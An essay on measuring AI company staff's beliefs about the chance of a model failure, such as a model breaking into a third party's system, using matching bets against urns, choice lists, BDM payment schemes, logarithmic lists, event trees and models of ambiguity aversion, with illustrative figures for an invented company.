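In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for splitting a broad question into narrow ones, because a broad question makes an expert weigh many factors at once, while narrow ones are easier to answer and show which step contributes most to the risk. They work at SaferAI, which builds numerical models of AI risk, and have concentrated on criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. They acknowledge that a list of steps always leaves out some ways an attack could happen, and that experts may imagine different mechanisms for each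 step, so that their combined answers describe no coherent scenario.

A critic suggested to SaferAI that experts would do better if asked directly about the outcome. He worried that multiplying narrow estimates would miss the most important effects. For example, attacks might become more common once criminals found them profitable, and defenders might respond by spending more on security. Experts who judge the overall damage can take both into account.

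The authors replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and to agree on. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, and argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the organisers' model, and asking only about the steps hides that disagreement. The authors answered that people who disagree about the total may just be imagining different scenarios. They cited a textbook that refers to three older studies in favour of splitting questions into steps, but conceded that they didn't know whether the gain remains when the answers are combined. They hope to try both methods and compare the results.

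The critic has the stronger argument when the break-in is well defined. The strongest objection to a broad question is that people interpret it differently, and the clarity test removes most of those differences. Two engineers can imagine quite different routes into a third party's system and still be betting on the same event. The direct question also covers routes that nobody has thought of.

Splitting can also introduce an arithmetic error. Suppose an engineer expects at most one attempt and gives it a 20% chance. She thinks the safeguards would miss 70% of attempts, and that half of attempts are skilled enough to succeed if nothing stops them. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7%. But skilled attempts may also be harder to detect. If the safeguards miss 90% of the skilled attempts and 50% of the rest, which would fail anyway, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9%. The facilitator can avoid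 this mistake by asking how likely an attempt is to succeed *given that it has got past the safeguards*.

Narrow questions are still worth asking, but they should come after the broad one so that they don't influence its answer. If an engineer matches the break-in at 7% but her answers about the steps multiply to 1%, she has either thought of a route that the steps leave out or made a mistake in one of her answers. The facilitator should show her both figures and ask which she wants to change. Answers about the steps also help the company decide where to focus its effort, since an engineer who fears weak safeguards and one who fears a reckless model may both stop at 70 red balls.

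## Running the comparison step by step

Once the company has defined the failure and appointed a panel to rule on it, a facilitator can offer the bets to each member of staff in turn. A second engineer, for example, has studied the safeguards and gives a break-in a lower chance than the colleague who stopped at 70 red balls. She again chooses between two bets with a $1,000 prize. The first, "the bet on the failure", pays if the panel finds by 30 November 2027 that the failure happened. The second pays if a red ball is drawn from an urn of 1,000 balls. Her figures are illustrative.

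### Preparing the engineer

Everyone should start the session by reading the same file, which contains the full definition of the failure, the forecast of use, the results of safety tests and a record of earlier incidents. If staff read different files, their answers may differ for that reason alone, and the company could mistake this for a difference in judgement. Engineers will often know things that the file leaves out. They should use this knowledge in their answers and write it down at the end of the session.

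The facilitator then explains the bets and the payment. In the first experiment of *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022), students watched a ten-minute video about both before betting on their own scores in a reasoning test. A video gives every participant the same explanation, which is useful when the facilitator may have views about the release. Abdellaoui and colleagues also told their participants that there were no right or wrong answers. That would sound odd here, since the model will either break in or not, so it is more accurate to say that the company doesn't expect a particular answer.

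The facilitator next asks a practice question with a known answer. Suppose a bag holds 40 tickets and only one wins. The chance of drawing it is 2.5%, so the engineer should be indifferent when the urn holds 25 red balls. If she stops at 250, she has probably put the decimal point in the wrong place, and she might make the same mistake when judging the failure. The facilitator should add a second practice question with a much larger chance, so that she doesn't take 25 as a hint.

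She then takes a short comprehension check. It might ask who decides whether the failure happened, what happens to the bets if the company withdraws the model, and which bet she would get after a given answer and draw. Burfurd and Wilkening (2018) tested the effect of omitting such a check in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*. Their participants saw one ball and judged which of two buckets it had come from, a task with a calculable answer. Dropping the quiz, which had added only two and a half minutes to the session, raised the average error from 11 to 20 percentage points. Without it, about 26% of answers were 0 or 100, which the evidence could never justify.

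Laboratories can turn away people who fail, as Abdellaoui and colleagues did with 31 of 264 students, who received a flat payment. A company can't be so strict, because the person who fails may know the most about the safeguards. The facilitator should explain again, ask new questions, and record that the person needed a second attempt.

### Searching a 1,000-ball urn

The facilitator now offers the engineer seven urns, one at a time, each against the bet on the failure.

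| Red balls in 1,000 | Her choice | Where her matching probability lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Urn | Below 10% |
| 10 | Failure | 1% to 10% |
| 50 | Urn | 1% to 5% |
| 20 | Urn | 1% to 2% |
| 15 | Failure | 1.5% to 2% |
| 18 | Failure | 1.8% to 2% |
| 19 | No preference | 1.9% |

Her matching probability is 19 in 1,000, or 0.019. This kind of search is called *bisection* because each question divides the remaining range. Exact halving would start at 500 red balls and take about ten questions to narrow the range to a single ball, since ten halvings divide it by 1,024. The facilitator saved time by starting at 100. But staff may take the first urn as a hint of what the company expects, so it would be sensible to start some at 100 and others at 500.

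Few searches end in exact indifference. In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017), students bet on the temperature in Rotterdam and New York and could click "no preference", but they did so in only 0.8% of the lists of choices they completed. More often, the engineer would bet on the failure at 18 red balls and on the urn at 19, and the facilitator would take the midpoint, 18.5.

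The size of the steps also limits what the search can find. One experiment in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* located matching probabilities to within one percentage point, and the other to within five. With steps of five points, the company would learn only that this engineer's answer lies below 5%. Steps of a tenth of a point avoid this, though she may not be able to tell 18 red balls from 21 if the facilitator asks again the next day.

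### Confirming the answer and reversing the bet

After the search, the facilitator tells the engineer that her answers imply she would rather bet on the failure if the urn holds 18 red balls or fewer, and on the urn if it holds 20 or more. She can change any of this before confirming it.

Confirmation catches mistakes that bisection can't correct. Suppose she had clicked on the failure by mistake when the urn held 50 red balls. Every later urn would have held between 50 and 100 red balls, so she would have chosen the urn each time. The search would have ended just above 50, more than two and a half times her real answer.

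The facilitator then repeats the whole search for a bet that pays $1,000 if the panel has found no failure by the deadline. If the staff member weighs unknown chances as she weighs known ones, she should be indifferent at 981 red balls. It may help to describe that urn as having 19 losing balls. Suppose she stops at 975 instead. Her two matching probabilities then add up to 0.994, and the second implies a 2.5% chance of failure, compared with 1.9% from the first. The six-ball difference is small relative to 975 but nearly a third of 19. The facilitator shouldn't press her to close the gap, because it may reflect her attitude to ambiguity rather than a mistake. Half the staff should start with the "no failure" bet, in case the order affects the answers.

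A company that asks about several periods, such as 30, 60 and 90 days, should show all the answers on one screen at the end. This makes it easier for an engineer to notice a contradiction, such as giving a higher chance for 30 days than for 90. Abdellaoui and colleagues used such a screen in an experiment on exam marks, and most participants' answers rose consistently as the event grew to include more marks. Contradictions were more common in their experiment on temperatures, which had no such screen, but the different subject matter may explain part of the difference.

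Last, the engineer writes down her reasons before she hears anyone else's answer. She should describe the most likely way for the failure to happen, the evidence that mattered most to her, and what would change her mind. These notes can show that she misread the definition. Since everyone writes them, the company can check both low and high answers for misreadings.

### Bisection, choice lists and sliders

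With bisection, the engineer answers one simple question at a time. The facilitator could also show her a *choice list*, where each row offers a choice between the bet on the failure and an urn with more red balls than the last. She marks the row where she switches to the urn. The list shows the whole range at once, but 1,000 rows would be tedious to read. *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu* (Holt and Smith, 2016) avoids this problem by using a two-stage menu. The engineer could first pick a range, such as 0 to 50 red balls, then find the exact number in that range at which she switches.

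Lists take longer than typing in a number. Burfurd and Wilkening's participants spent an average of 40 seconds on each two-stage list, compared with 22 seconds to state a number after instructions that compared the known chance to drawing chips from a bag. Accuracy was about the same. The extra 18 seconds hardly matter to a company asking about one or two events, so the errors that lists can lead to are a more important drawback.

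An engineer might choose the urn at 15 red balls, the failure at 18 and the urn again at 20. This multiple switching leaves her without a single matching probability. Software can prevent it by filling in the remaining rows after her first switch, as the program in the temperature study did, but the company then loses a warning that she was confused or guessing. Bisection also hides contradictions, because it never returns to a range she has ruled out. The facilitator can check for contradictions by repeating an earlier question, and the temperature study repeated two for each city.

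A list can also pull answers towards its middle, since someone who is unsure may think the middle is a reasonable place to switch. Suppose this moves the engineer a tenth of the way from 19 towards the middle row. On a list from 0 to 1,000 red balls, she would switch at about 67, more than tripling her answer. On a list from 0 to 100, she would switch at about 22. The shorter list distorts her answer less, but she can infer from it that the company expects an answer below 10%. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found in *Measuring risk aversion with lists* that removing rows from a widely used list made people appear systematically less averse to risk. Their list measured attitudes to risk, but a list that measures belief could be just as sensitive to which rows it contains.

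A slider is quick, and the engineer can watch the urn fill with red balls as she moves it, but its starting point is a problem when chances are small. Abdellaoui and colleagues had participants state probabilities on a slider that began at zero. In just under 10% of cases the answer was below 0.1, although at least a quarter of the earlier draws had shown the colour in question. The researchers suspected a lack of effort. If a slider from 0 to 1,000 starts at zero, a considered answer of 19 looks much like the answer of somebody who barely moved it. The slider should therefore start at a random point and not accept an answer until the engineer has moved it.

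The number of red balls can also increase from zero until she says that she would rather have the urn. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found a "clock" of this kind more accurate than asking for a number when some participants might not understand the incentives.

The best choice for a company is probably the two-step design that Abdellaoui and colleagues used for matching probabilities. Bisection first fills in a choice list. The participant then checks the list, corrects it if necessary and confirms it, and only the confirmed list counts for payment. This gives the engineer easy questions and a chance to correct mistakes, but she may approve the list without checking it. In their related procedure for probability intervals, the researchers made participants move the cursors through the choices before they could continue.

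Vecon Lab's *Elicitation Procedures* (2020) is a program that can run a choice menu on an event the organiser names, such as a candidate winning an election. It uses whole-number chances out of 100, however, so this engineer would have to round 1.9 to 2, and a colleague who believed 0.2% would have to answer 0 or 1.

### How the payment rewards a true answer

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a payment scheme in 1964 for finding out what people would pay for something. Economists later adapted it to probabilities. After the engineer has confirmed her answer, the facilitator draws a random number from 1 to 1,000. If the number is lower than her answer, she gets the bet on the failure. Otherwise she gets a bet on an urn with that number of red balls. Her answer affects which bet she gets, but not how many red balls are in the urn.

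Suppose she believes the bet on the failure has a 1.9% chance of paying. The table shows her chance of winning if she answers truthfully, overstates or understates.

| Number drawn | She answers 19 | She answers 40 | She answers 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Failure, 1.9% | Failure, 1.9% | Failure, 1.9% |
| 12 | Failure, 1.9% | Failure, 1.9% | Urn, 1.2% |
| 30 | Urn, 3.0% | Failure, 1.9% | Urn, 3.0% |
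| 600 | Urn, 60% | Urn, 60% | Urn, 60% |

If she overstates and the facilitator draws 30, she is left with the bet on the failure when she could have had a better urn. If she understates and he draws 12, she gets an urn worse than the bet she gave up. A false answer gives her the worse option if the number falls between that answer and the truth, and otherwise changes nothing, so lying never helps her. The incentive to answer truthfully is weak at chances as small as this, though, because the number will seldom fall in that gap.

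People often find the scheme baffling when experimenters describe it as a kind of auction. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list of questions. In his first example, each row is a choice between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, which rises from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. You say where you would switch from the cheeseburger to the money, and he fills in the other answers, picks one row at random, and gives you what you chose in that row. The engineer's list has 1,000 rows, with a bet on the failure in place of the cheeseburger and urns in place of the money.

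Healy shows that the truth-telling argument needs only a mild assumption, which he calls monotonicity: a person never prefers one random payment to another that is at least as good whichever row comes up. This doesn't require expected utility, but it does require her to treat each row as a separate choice, which some people don't do. In an earlier experiment that Healy describes, participants didn't answer truthfully when all the rows were on one screen, but they did when each row had its own screen and the order was random. He still recommends the single list because separate screens are seldom practical and the answers in that experiment were right on average.

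### Why the search itself should not pay

Skipping the list and paying her for one of the choices she made during bisection could let her profit from a false choice, because her choices determine which urns she sees next.

Suppose the facilitator starts at 500 red balls, halves the range each time, and pays the engineer according to one of her first four choices, picked at random. If she answers truthfully, she takes the urns with 500, 250, 125 and 62 red balls, and her average chance of winning is about 23%. If she instead pretends to prefer betting on the failure to the first urn, he next offers her an urn with 750 red balls. She takes that urn, then the ones with 625 and 562. Her bet on the failure has only a 1.9% chance of winning, but her average chance rises to about 49%. The search also wrongly puts her matching probability above 50%.

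This can happen whenever earlier answers shape later questions, a risk described in the temperature study. A careless answer can also distort the questions that follow. Paying from the confirmed list removes the reward for manipulation, because the list contains the same 1,000 rows whatever she said during the search, and each row is equally likely to count. The facilitator should tell her this before the first question, or she may try to steer the search anyway.

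### Real or imaginary money

The company could ask the same questions without paying anyone. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that decision analysts often ask about bets without necessarily paying on them. The engineer would still have a concrete comparison to think about, but she would lose no money by giving a low number to please her managers.

The company can afford to pay real prizes. An engineer with a low matching probability will nearly always receive an urn, and the number drawn averages about 500, so the expected cost of a $1,000 prize is about $500 per person. For 20 staff, that is about $10,000. The company could cut this to about $500 by choosing one of the 20 at random and paying only that person. Healy points out that this preserves the incentive in theory, though it makes each choice less likely to matter and may change how people behave.

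Payment also depends on the panel's ruling, since Healy knows of no strictly incentive-compatible way to measure beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify. The engineer must wait until 15 December 2027 for her money, so the prize may feel remote. The evidence that payment improves answers is mixed. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that elaborate incentives don't always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. If the company can't pay for legal or ethical reasons, it should still ask about the bets and record that they were hypothetical.

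If it does pay, it should draw the number after the panel has ruled. If it draws the number right after the session, an engineer could spend 90 days knowing that she will get $1,000 only if the model breaks into somebody's computer. With a later draw, she doesn't know which bet she holds, and the chance that it is the bet on the failure is less than 2%.

A prize for "no failure" avoids paying staff for harm and may be easier to defend in public, but an engineer who discovers a break-in might be tempted to keep quiet. Either prize can give her a reason, unrelated to her belief, to bet on one side. Asking about both failure and no failure at least shows whether the choice of prize affects her answer.

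Paying at random for one of the two sides creates a further difficulty if she dislikes ambiguity. Suppose she holds a bet on the failure from one list and a bet on no failure from the other, and a coin toss decides which counts. She then has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the model does. Because that chance is known, she may accept the two bets more readily than she would accept either alone, with its unknown chance. Healy warns more generally that experimenters shouldn't trust payment schemes of this type if people are averse to ambiguity but don't care whether the random draw comes before or after the uncertain event. The company can prevent this particular hedge by telling each person before the first choice which side is for real money, and assigning half the staff to each.

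## Measuring chances of one in a hundred and below

Both engineers so far put the chance of a break-in above 1%, where an urn of 1,000 balls works well. AI companies also worry about failures that their staff consider much less likely. Anne Beachey gives a reason for this in the appendix to Uppuluri's *Rare Events*, a report on nuclear safety from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. She cites George Morlat's remark that a catastrophic event has to be rare, because otherwise nobody would have got into a situation where it could happen. If core meltdowns were common, she adds, governments wouldn't allow nuclear plants. Similarly, a company whose staff put the chance of a disaster at 20% presumably wouldn't release the model. This argument is about what people believe before a release, and they may be wrong.

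Some industries must keep the chance of certain failures far below one in a hundred. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have no such limit, but differences between small chances still matter to them. If 200 similar releases each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%, compared with about 2% if each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance.

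Suppose the invented company also asks about a worse version of the break-in, in which the model shuts down an essential service, such as a hospital or a water supply, for at least a day. A third engineer puts the chance of any break-in at 5% and the chance of this shutdown at 1 in 1,000. All figures for the invented company are illustrative.

### Why a wheel or a small urn is too coarse

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned experts' judgements into probabilities. In place of an urn, the group often used a wheel with a red and a blue sector of adjustable size. It considered the wheel useful only for chances between 10% and 90%, because people have trouble telling small sectors apart. On a wheel 30 centimetres across, a sector with a 1 in 1,000 chance is less than a millimetre wide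 at the rim, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide.

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked volunteers recruited through a student newspaper to estimate the chance that a spinner's arrow would stop in the dark sector. When the true chance was 0.2%, the average answers of his three groups ranged from 0.7% to 1.0%. When it was 1.6%, they ranged from 2.1% to 3.1%. So people could tell which sector was larger, but their average answers were only three or four times as high for a sector eight times as large.

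An urn of 100 balls can't distinguish between chances below 1 in 100. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 and someone who believes it is 1 in 10,000 would both bet on the urn if it held one red ball, and neither would if it held none. With 1,000 balls, the facilitator can measure the third engineer's belief but still can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

### Larger urns and repeated draws

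A bigger urn can represent smaller chances. Instead of buying 100,000 balls, the company can roll five ten-sided dice, one for each digit, which give every number from 00000 to 99999 the same chance. If 100 of these numbers win, the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, and if 10 win, it is 1 in 10,000.

But large numbers can mislead people. Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge an unlikely event as less likely when its chance is given as a ratio of small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than as a ratio of larger ones, such as 10 in 200. If this happens here, 100 winning numbers in 100,000 will look more attractive than one red ball in 1,000. The engineer would then accept fewer winning numbers, and her matching probability would come out too low. The company should at least use the same total for everyone, or it may mistake the effect of different totals for a difference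 between people.

Repeated draws or tosses of familiar objects can produce small chances. The chance of seven heads in a row from a fair coin is 1 in 128. The Stanford group suggested ten in a row as a reference event, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Each extra toss halves the chance, so the facilitator can't make fine adjustments. A more serious problem is that many people don't realize how quickly the chance shrinks.

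Fischhoff's study mainly concerned chances of 1% or less. He showed people 12 sets of three spinners and asked for the chance that all three arrows in a set would stop on the dark part. Some participants imagined winning $100 if this happened, some imagined the spinners turning one after another, and others saw only percentages. The chance of all three arrows stopping there can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one doing so, yet fewer than a quarter of the 210 participants stayed within this limit for all 12 sets. When the true chance was 0.2%, the average answer was 7.7%. Even participants who exceeded the limit no more than twice gave an average of 1.5%.

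In another part of the study, participants coloured three blank spinners to create a lottery with a target chance of winning, which is similar to how an engineer adjusts a reference event. When the target was 2 in 1,000, the chances they created averaged about one in a million (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers).

This error is worrying for a safety judgement because overestimating the reference event leads people to understate the risk. Suppose an engineer believes that a failure has a 1.5% chance, and that three spinners also have a 1.5% chance of all stopping in the dark, when the true figure is 0.2%. She will be indifferent between betting on the failure and betting on the spinners, so the facilitator will record 0.2%. Fischhoff measured stated probabilities rather than matching choices, but his participants were also willing to pay more for these lotteries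 than the true chances justified, so the mistake probably affects bets too.

The company could instead ask about a more common event, such as a shutdown caused by any of 20 companies' models. That bet would be easier to match, but someone would then have to work out one model's share of the risk. People are also poor at judging the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Fischhoff's participants gave an average chance of 67% that at least one of 12 spinners would stop in the dark area, while their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6%.

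### Rare events from everyday life

A facilitator might compare the shutdown with a royal flush in poker, or with dying in a particular kind of accident. A royal flush in five cards has a chance of 1 in 649,740, but few players know this. Fatal accidents are worse for comparison, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dying from causes that the news reports disproportionately. If the engineer doesn't know the chance of the reference event, she is comparing one ambiguous bet with another, and the facilitator has no number to record when she is indifferent between them. He could tell her the chance, but then she would be relying on his figure rather than her experience of the event, so the event would have no advantage over the dice.

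Familiarity doesn't stop people from misjudging the chance of combined events either. Fischhoff asked 43 people to think of events from their own lives and the news that they believed had a set chance of happening, such as 10% or 25%. They then judged the chance that three of these events would all happen. In 42% of cases, they gave the combination a higher chance than the least likely of the three events.

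Using lengths of time avoids most of these difficulties. A computer could pick a random moment in a week, and the engineer would win if that moment fell within a stated period. The chances are exact, and the periods are familiar to her.

| Chance | Winning numbers out of 100,000 | Winning period in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | About 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | About 10 minutes |
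| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | About 1 minute |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | About 6 seconds |

People may not judge minutes any better than they judge balls, so a company should test this method on practice questions with known answers before relying on it.

### Lists that rise by factors of ten or three

The rows of that table could also serve as a choice list. On an ordinary list with equal steps, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are almost together at the bottom, while most rows offer chances the engineer would never consider. A logarithmic list multiplies the chance by the same factor at each row, so every order of magnitude gets the same number of rows. Murray and colleagues describe a similar approach in other work on AI risk that sorts likelihoods into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of asking for precise probabilities.

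If the urn's chance rises by a factor of ten at each step, an engineer might prefer betting on the shutdown to an urn at 1 in 10,000, but prefer the urn at 1 in 1,000. Her belief could be anywhere between those two chances. A natural single estimate is the geometric midpoint, √(0.0001 × 0.001), or about 1 in 3,200, which is wrong by a factor of at most 3.2. The ordinary midpoint, 1 in 1,818, could be too high by a factor of 5.5. Steps of roughly three (1, 3, 10, 30 and so on in 100,000) reduce the largest possible error to a factor of about 1.8 and need only twice as many rows. She may not be able to distinguish finer steps.

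The chance in each row should be written as "one in 1,000" rather than 0.001, because the Stanford group found that people could tell "one in 100" from "one in 1,000" more easily than 0.01 from 0.001.

A logarithmic list can still pull answers towards its middle, and the effect is harder to spot than on an equal-step list. If the list runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, its middle row is 1 in 1,000, which looks more like a considered judgement than 50% does. The facilitator could check for this by giving different people lists with different ends and seeing whether their answers change with the range.

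### Why payment barely rewards accuracy

Even with a perfectly clear reference event, the payment scheme described earlier gives the engineer only a weak incentive to answer truthfully when the chances are small. To calculate exactly how weak, we write p for her belief and r for her answer, and assume that the facilitator's draw is equally likely to produce any chance from 0 to 1.

The draw falls below her answer with probability r. She then holds the bet on the failure, which she thinks will win with probability p, so this case adds p·r to her chance of winning.

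With probability 1 − r, she gets an urn. Its chance lies between r and 1, so it averages (1 + r)/2. This adds (1 − r)(1 + r)/2, or (1 − r²)/2.

Her total chance of winning is therefore

W(r) = p·r + (1 − r²)/2

If she answers truthfully, r = p and the total is (1 + p²)/2. The cost of a false answer is the difference between the two:

W(p) − W(r) = (1 + p²)/2 − p·r − (1 − r²)/2 = (r − p)²/2

The third engineer believes the chance is 0.001. If she answers 0.01, she loses on average (0.009)²/2 = 0.0000405 of the prize, or about 4 cents out of $1,000. She loses only if the draw lands between 0.001 and 0.01, and even then the urn she gives up is only slightly better than her bet. Answering zero would cost her an average of a twentieth of a cent, too little to deter someone who wanted to reassure her manager.

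The company can raise the cost by drawing only from chances near the likely answers. If the draw is uniform from 0 to c, and both p and r lie in that range, the cost becomes (r − p)²/(2c). With c = 0.02, the answer of 0.01 costs about $2 instead of 4 cents.

But as with a short choice list, the engineer may take the range as a hint that the company expects an answer below 2%, or drift towards its middle, 1%, which is ten times her belief. A colleague who believes the chance is 5% will choose the bet on the failure every time, so the company learns only that his answer is above 2%. The facilitator has to fix the range before the sessions begin, because fitting it to each person's first answer would again let staff profit from a false one. He can tell staff that he chose the range to make the payment matter.

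Healy observes that drawing the rows where people are likely to switch more often can offset their near-indifference there, but is probably harder to explain. A logarithmic list does this with an even draw. Suppose it has ten rows, each equally likely to count, with chances running from 1 in 100,000 to 30 in 100 and each roughly three times the one before. The table gives the costs for someone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 and stands to win $1,000.

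| Urns in the draw | Cost of answering 1 in 100 | Cost of answering 1 in 10,000 | Average payout for a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chance from 0 to 100% | 4 cents | 0.04 cents | $500 |
| Every chance from 0 to 2% | $2.03 | 2 cents | $10 |
| Ten-row logarithmic list | 20 cents | 16 cents | $45 |

With either uniform draw, understating the chance by a factor of ten costs a hundredth as much as overstating it by the same factor. The logarithmic list penalises the two errors almost equally, so it is the better choice for a company worried about falsely reassuring answers. All these sums are small, but the payouts in the last two rows are small too, so the company could use the savings to offer a larger prize. If it drew from 0 to 2% and offered $50,000, the average payout would return to about $500, and answering 1 in 100 would cost about $101. However, a prize that large gives staff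 a stronger interest in whether the failure happens.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another way to avoid judging tiny chances is to break the shutdown into events that are each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Engineers call a branching diagram of these events an event tree. *Assessing Small Probabilities in Extreme Hazard Event Trees* (2021) describes the use of event trees for natural hazards that may occur only once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, for which little evidence exists. The third engineer might divide the shutdown as follows.

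| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Her estimate | Half of it | Double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into a third party's system | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| The system belongs to an essential service | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| The model gains control of something the service needs | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| The service stops for at least a day | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **All four** | **0.1%** | **0.00625%** | **1.6%** |

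Her estimates multiply to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. An error of a factor of two in one step would be unsurprising. But if all four estimates are twice what they should be, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times too high. The products in the last two columns, about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 62, differ by a factor of 256.

Errors may partly cancel. If each of four estimates were equally likely to be double or half the right figure, independently of the others, the product would have a three-in-eight chance of being exactly right, a one-in-two chance of being wrong by a factor of four, and only a one-in-eight chance of being wrong by a factor of sixteen. But one engineer's errors are unlikely to be independent. If she overrates the model's hacking skill, she will probably overestimate the chances of several steps. The tendency to pull small chances towards the middle could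 also inflate more than one estimate.

Fischhoff concluded that it is better to show people a small chance directly than as a combination of larger ones. But his results give some support to splitting a small chance into larger ones, provided that the facilitator does the multiplication. One group judged a single 12.5% sector at 12.3% on average, and 12.3% cubed is 0.19%, almost exactly the true chance for three such spinners. When the same group judged the three together, its average answer was 8%. However, the group could see the spinners, and nobody can see the chance that a model which has entered a hospital's network will gain control of something important.

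Splitting also strengthens the incentive to answer accurately, though by less than one might expect from the larger percentages. The company would have to cancel the bet on a later step if the earlier ones didn't happen, and the bet on the last step would stand only one time in 400 by the engineer's own figures. With a $1,000 prize and a draw from 0 to 100%, doubling all four of her answers would cost her about $2.76 if the company paid on every step, or 69 cents if it picked one step at random. Giving the same false total of 1.6% as a single answer would cost her 11 cents.

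Some safety arguments combine claims in the opposite way, so that failure follows if any one claim is false. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim. If five claims must all hold and the total chance of failure is to be 1 in 1,000, each can have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being false. Splitting this kind of argument into claims makes measurement harder, because each claim's chance of being false is smaller than the total chance of failure.

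As with the break-in, a list of steps can miss routes to disaster. In Uppuluri's report, Beachey recalls the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, whose researchers traced as many chains of events as they could that would lead to a nuclear catastrophe. They left out possibilities that became known only through the accident at Three Mile Island. If the invented company lists three separate routes to a shutdown at 1 in 10,000 each, and misses one at 1 in 1,000, its total will be about 3 in 10,000 instead of 13 in 10,000. It could add a line for "any other route", but nobody can split an unknown route into steps, so the engineer would have to match that line directly on the logarithmic list.

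## When people dislike or misjudge unknown odds

The proof that a matching probability equals a belief depends on the engineer weighing an unknown chance exactly as she would weigh a known chance of the same size, but many people don't do this. Some dislike betting when nobody can tell them the odds, and some hardly distinguish one unknown chance from another. Either habit changes the number of red balls at which a person stops, and the facilitator can't tell from that number alone how much it reflects the person's belief.

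### Ellsberg's urns

As the two-urn example showed, most people prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins the prize. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gives a second example with only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People usually prefer a $100 bet on red to a $100 bet on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely, since adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change which one they prefer.

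Ellsberg attributed these choices to ambiguity, which he said depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" about the odds. He collected his answers informally, some of them from leading economists. Some people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them that the choices conflicted with Savage's axioms. Showing people two or four balls drawn from the unknown urn made little difference. Ellsberg expected the results of research and development to seem ambiguous too, and a new AI model is a good example.

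He suggested that a cautious person values a bet by mixing two figures, the best estimate of its chance and the worst chance that still seems reasonable. For black, the best estimate is 1/3 and the worst case is zero. If the best estimate gets a weight of one quarter, as in Ellsberg's illustration, the bet is worth

¼ × 1/3 + ¾ × 0 = 1/12

This person thinks black has one chance in three, yet would exchange the bet for one on an urn with only 84 red balls in 1,000, because their matching probability for black is 1/12. For "red or yellow", the best estimate is 2/3 and the worst case is 1/3, which gives a matching probability of 5/12. Either black or "red or yellow" must happen, so the two matching probabilities ought to add up to 1, but they add up to only 1/2.

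In a safety judgement, an engineer who dislikes unknown odds will give up the bet on the failure for fewer red balls, so her matching probability understates the risk and makes her look more optimistic about the model than she is. If the facilitator offered only the bet on "no failure", the same dislike would make her look more pessimistic than she is.

People also prefer to bet on fields they feel they know, as Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite this work in their temperature study as evidence that people are less averse to ambiguity where they feel competent. Suppose a security specialist and a colleague from the billing team both believe that the failure has a 2% chance. The specialist likes betting on her own field and stops at 25 red balls for the failure and 985 for no failure. Her colleague avoids both bets and stops at 14 and 974. Her answer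 to the first question is nearly twice his, although they agree about the model. (All figures for the invented company are illustrative.) A separate motive is that people may like betting on events they can influence.

### Two beliefs behind the same answers

An engineer may have no single probability for the failure, only a *probability interval*, which runs from the lowest to the highest chance she regards as reasonable. The α-maxmin model, which economists associate with Leonid Hurwicz, describes how such a person might bet. She gives a weight of α to the end of the interval that is worse for her bet and the remaining weight to the better end. A bet on the failure is worse when the failure is less likely, so

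m(E) = α·low + (1 − α)·high

For the bet on no failure, the interval runs from 1 − high to 1 − low, and

m(not E) = α·(1 − high) + (1 − α)·(1 − low)

An α of 1 means a person considers only the worst case, and an α of one half means she weighs the worst and best cases equally. The model explains the results of Ellsberg's urn experiment if α is above one half. Someone who thinks the share of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1 has a matching probability of 1 − α for both red and black, which is 20% each when α is 0.8.

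The second engineer stopped at 19 red balls for the failure. Suppose she stops at 974 for no failure, one fewer than before, which keeps the figures round. At least two quite different people could have given these answers.

| | Nearly neutral but unsure | Very averse but fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability interval | 0.5% to 4.0% | about 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Matching probability, failure | 0.019 | 0.019 |
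| Matching probability, no failure | 0.974 | 0.974 |

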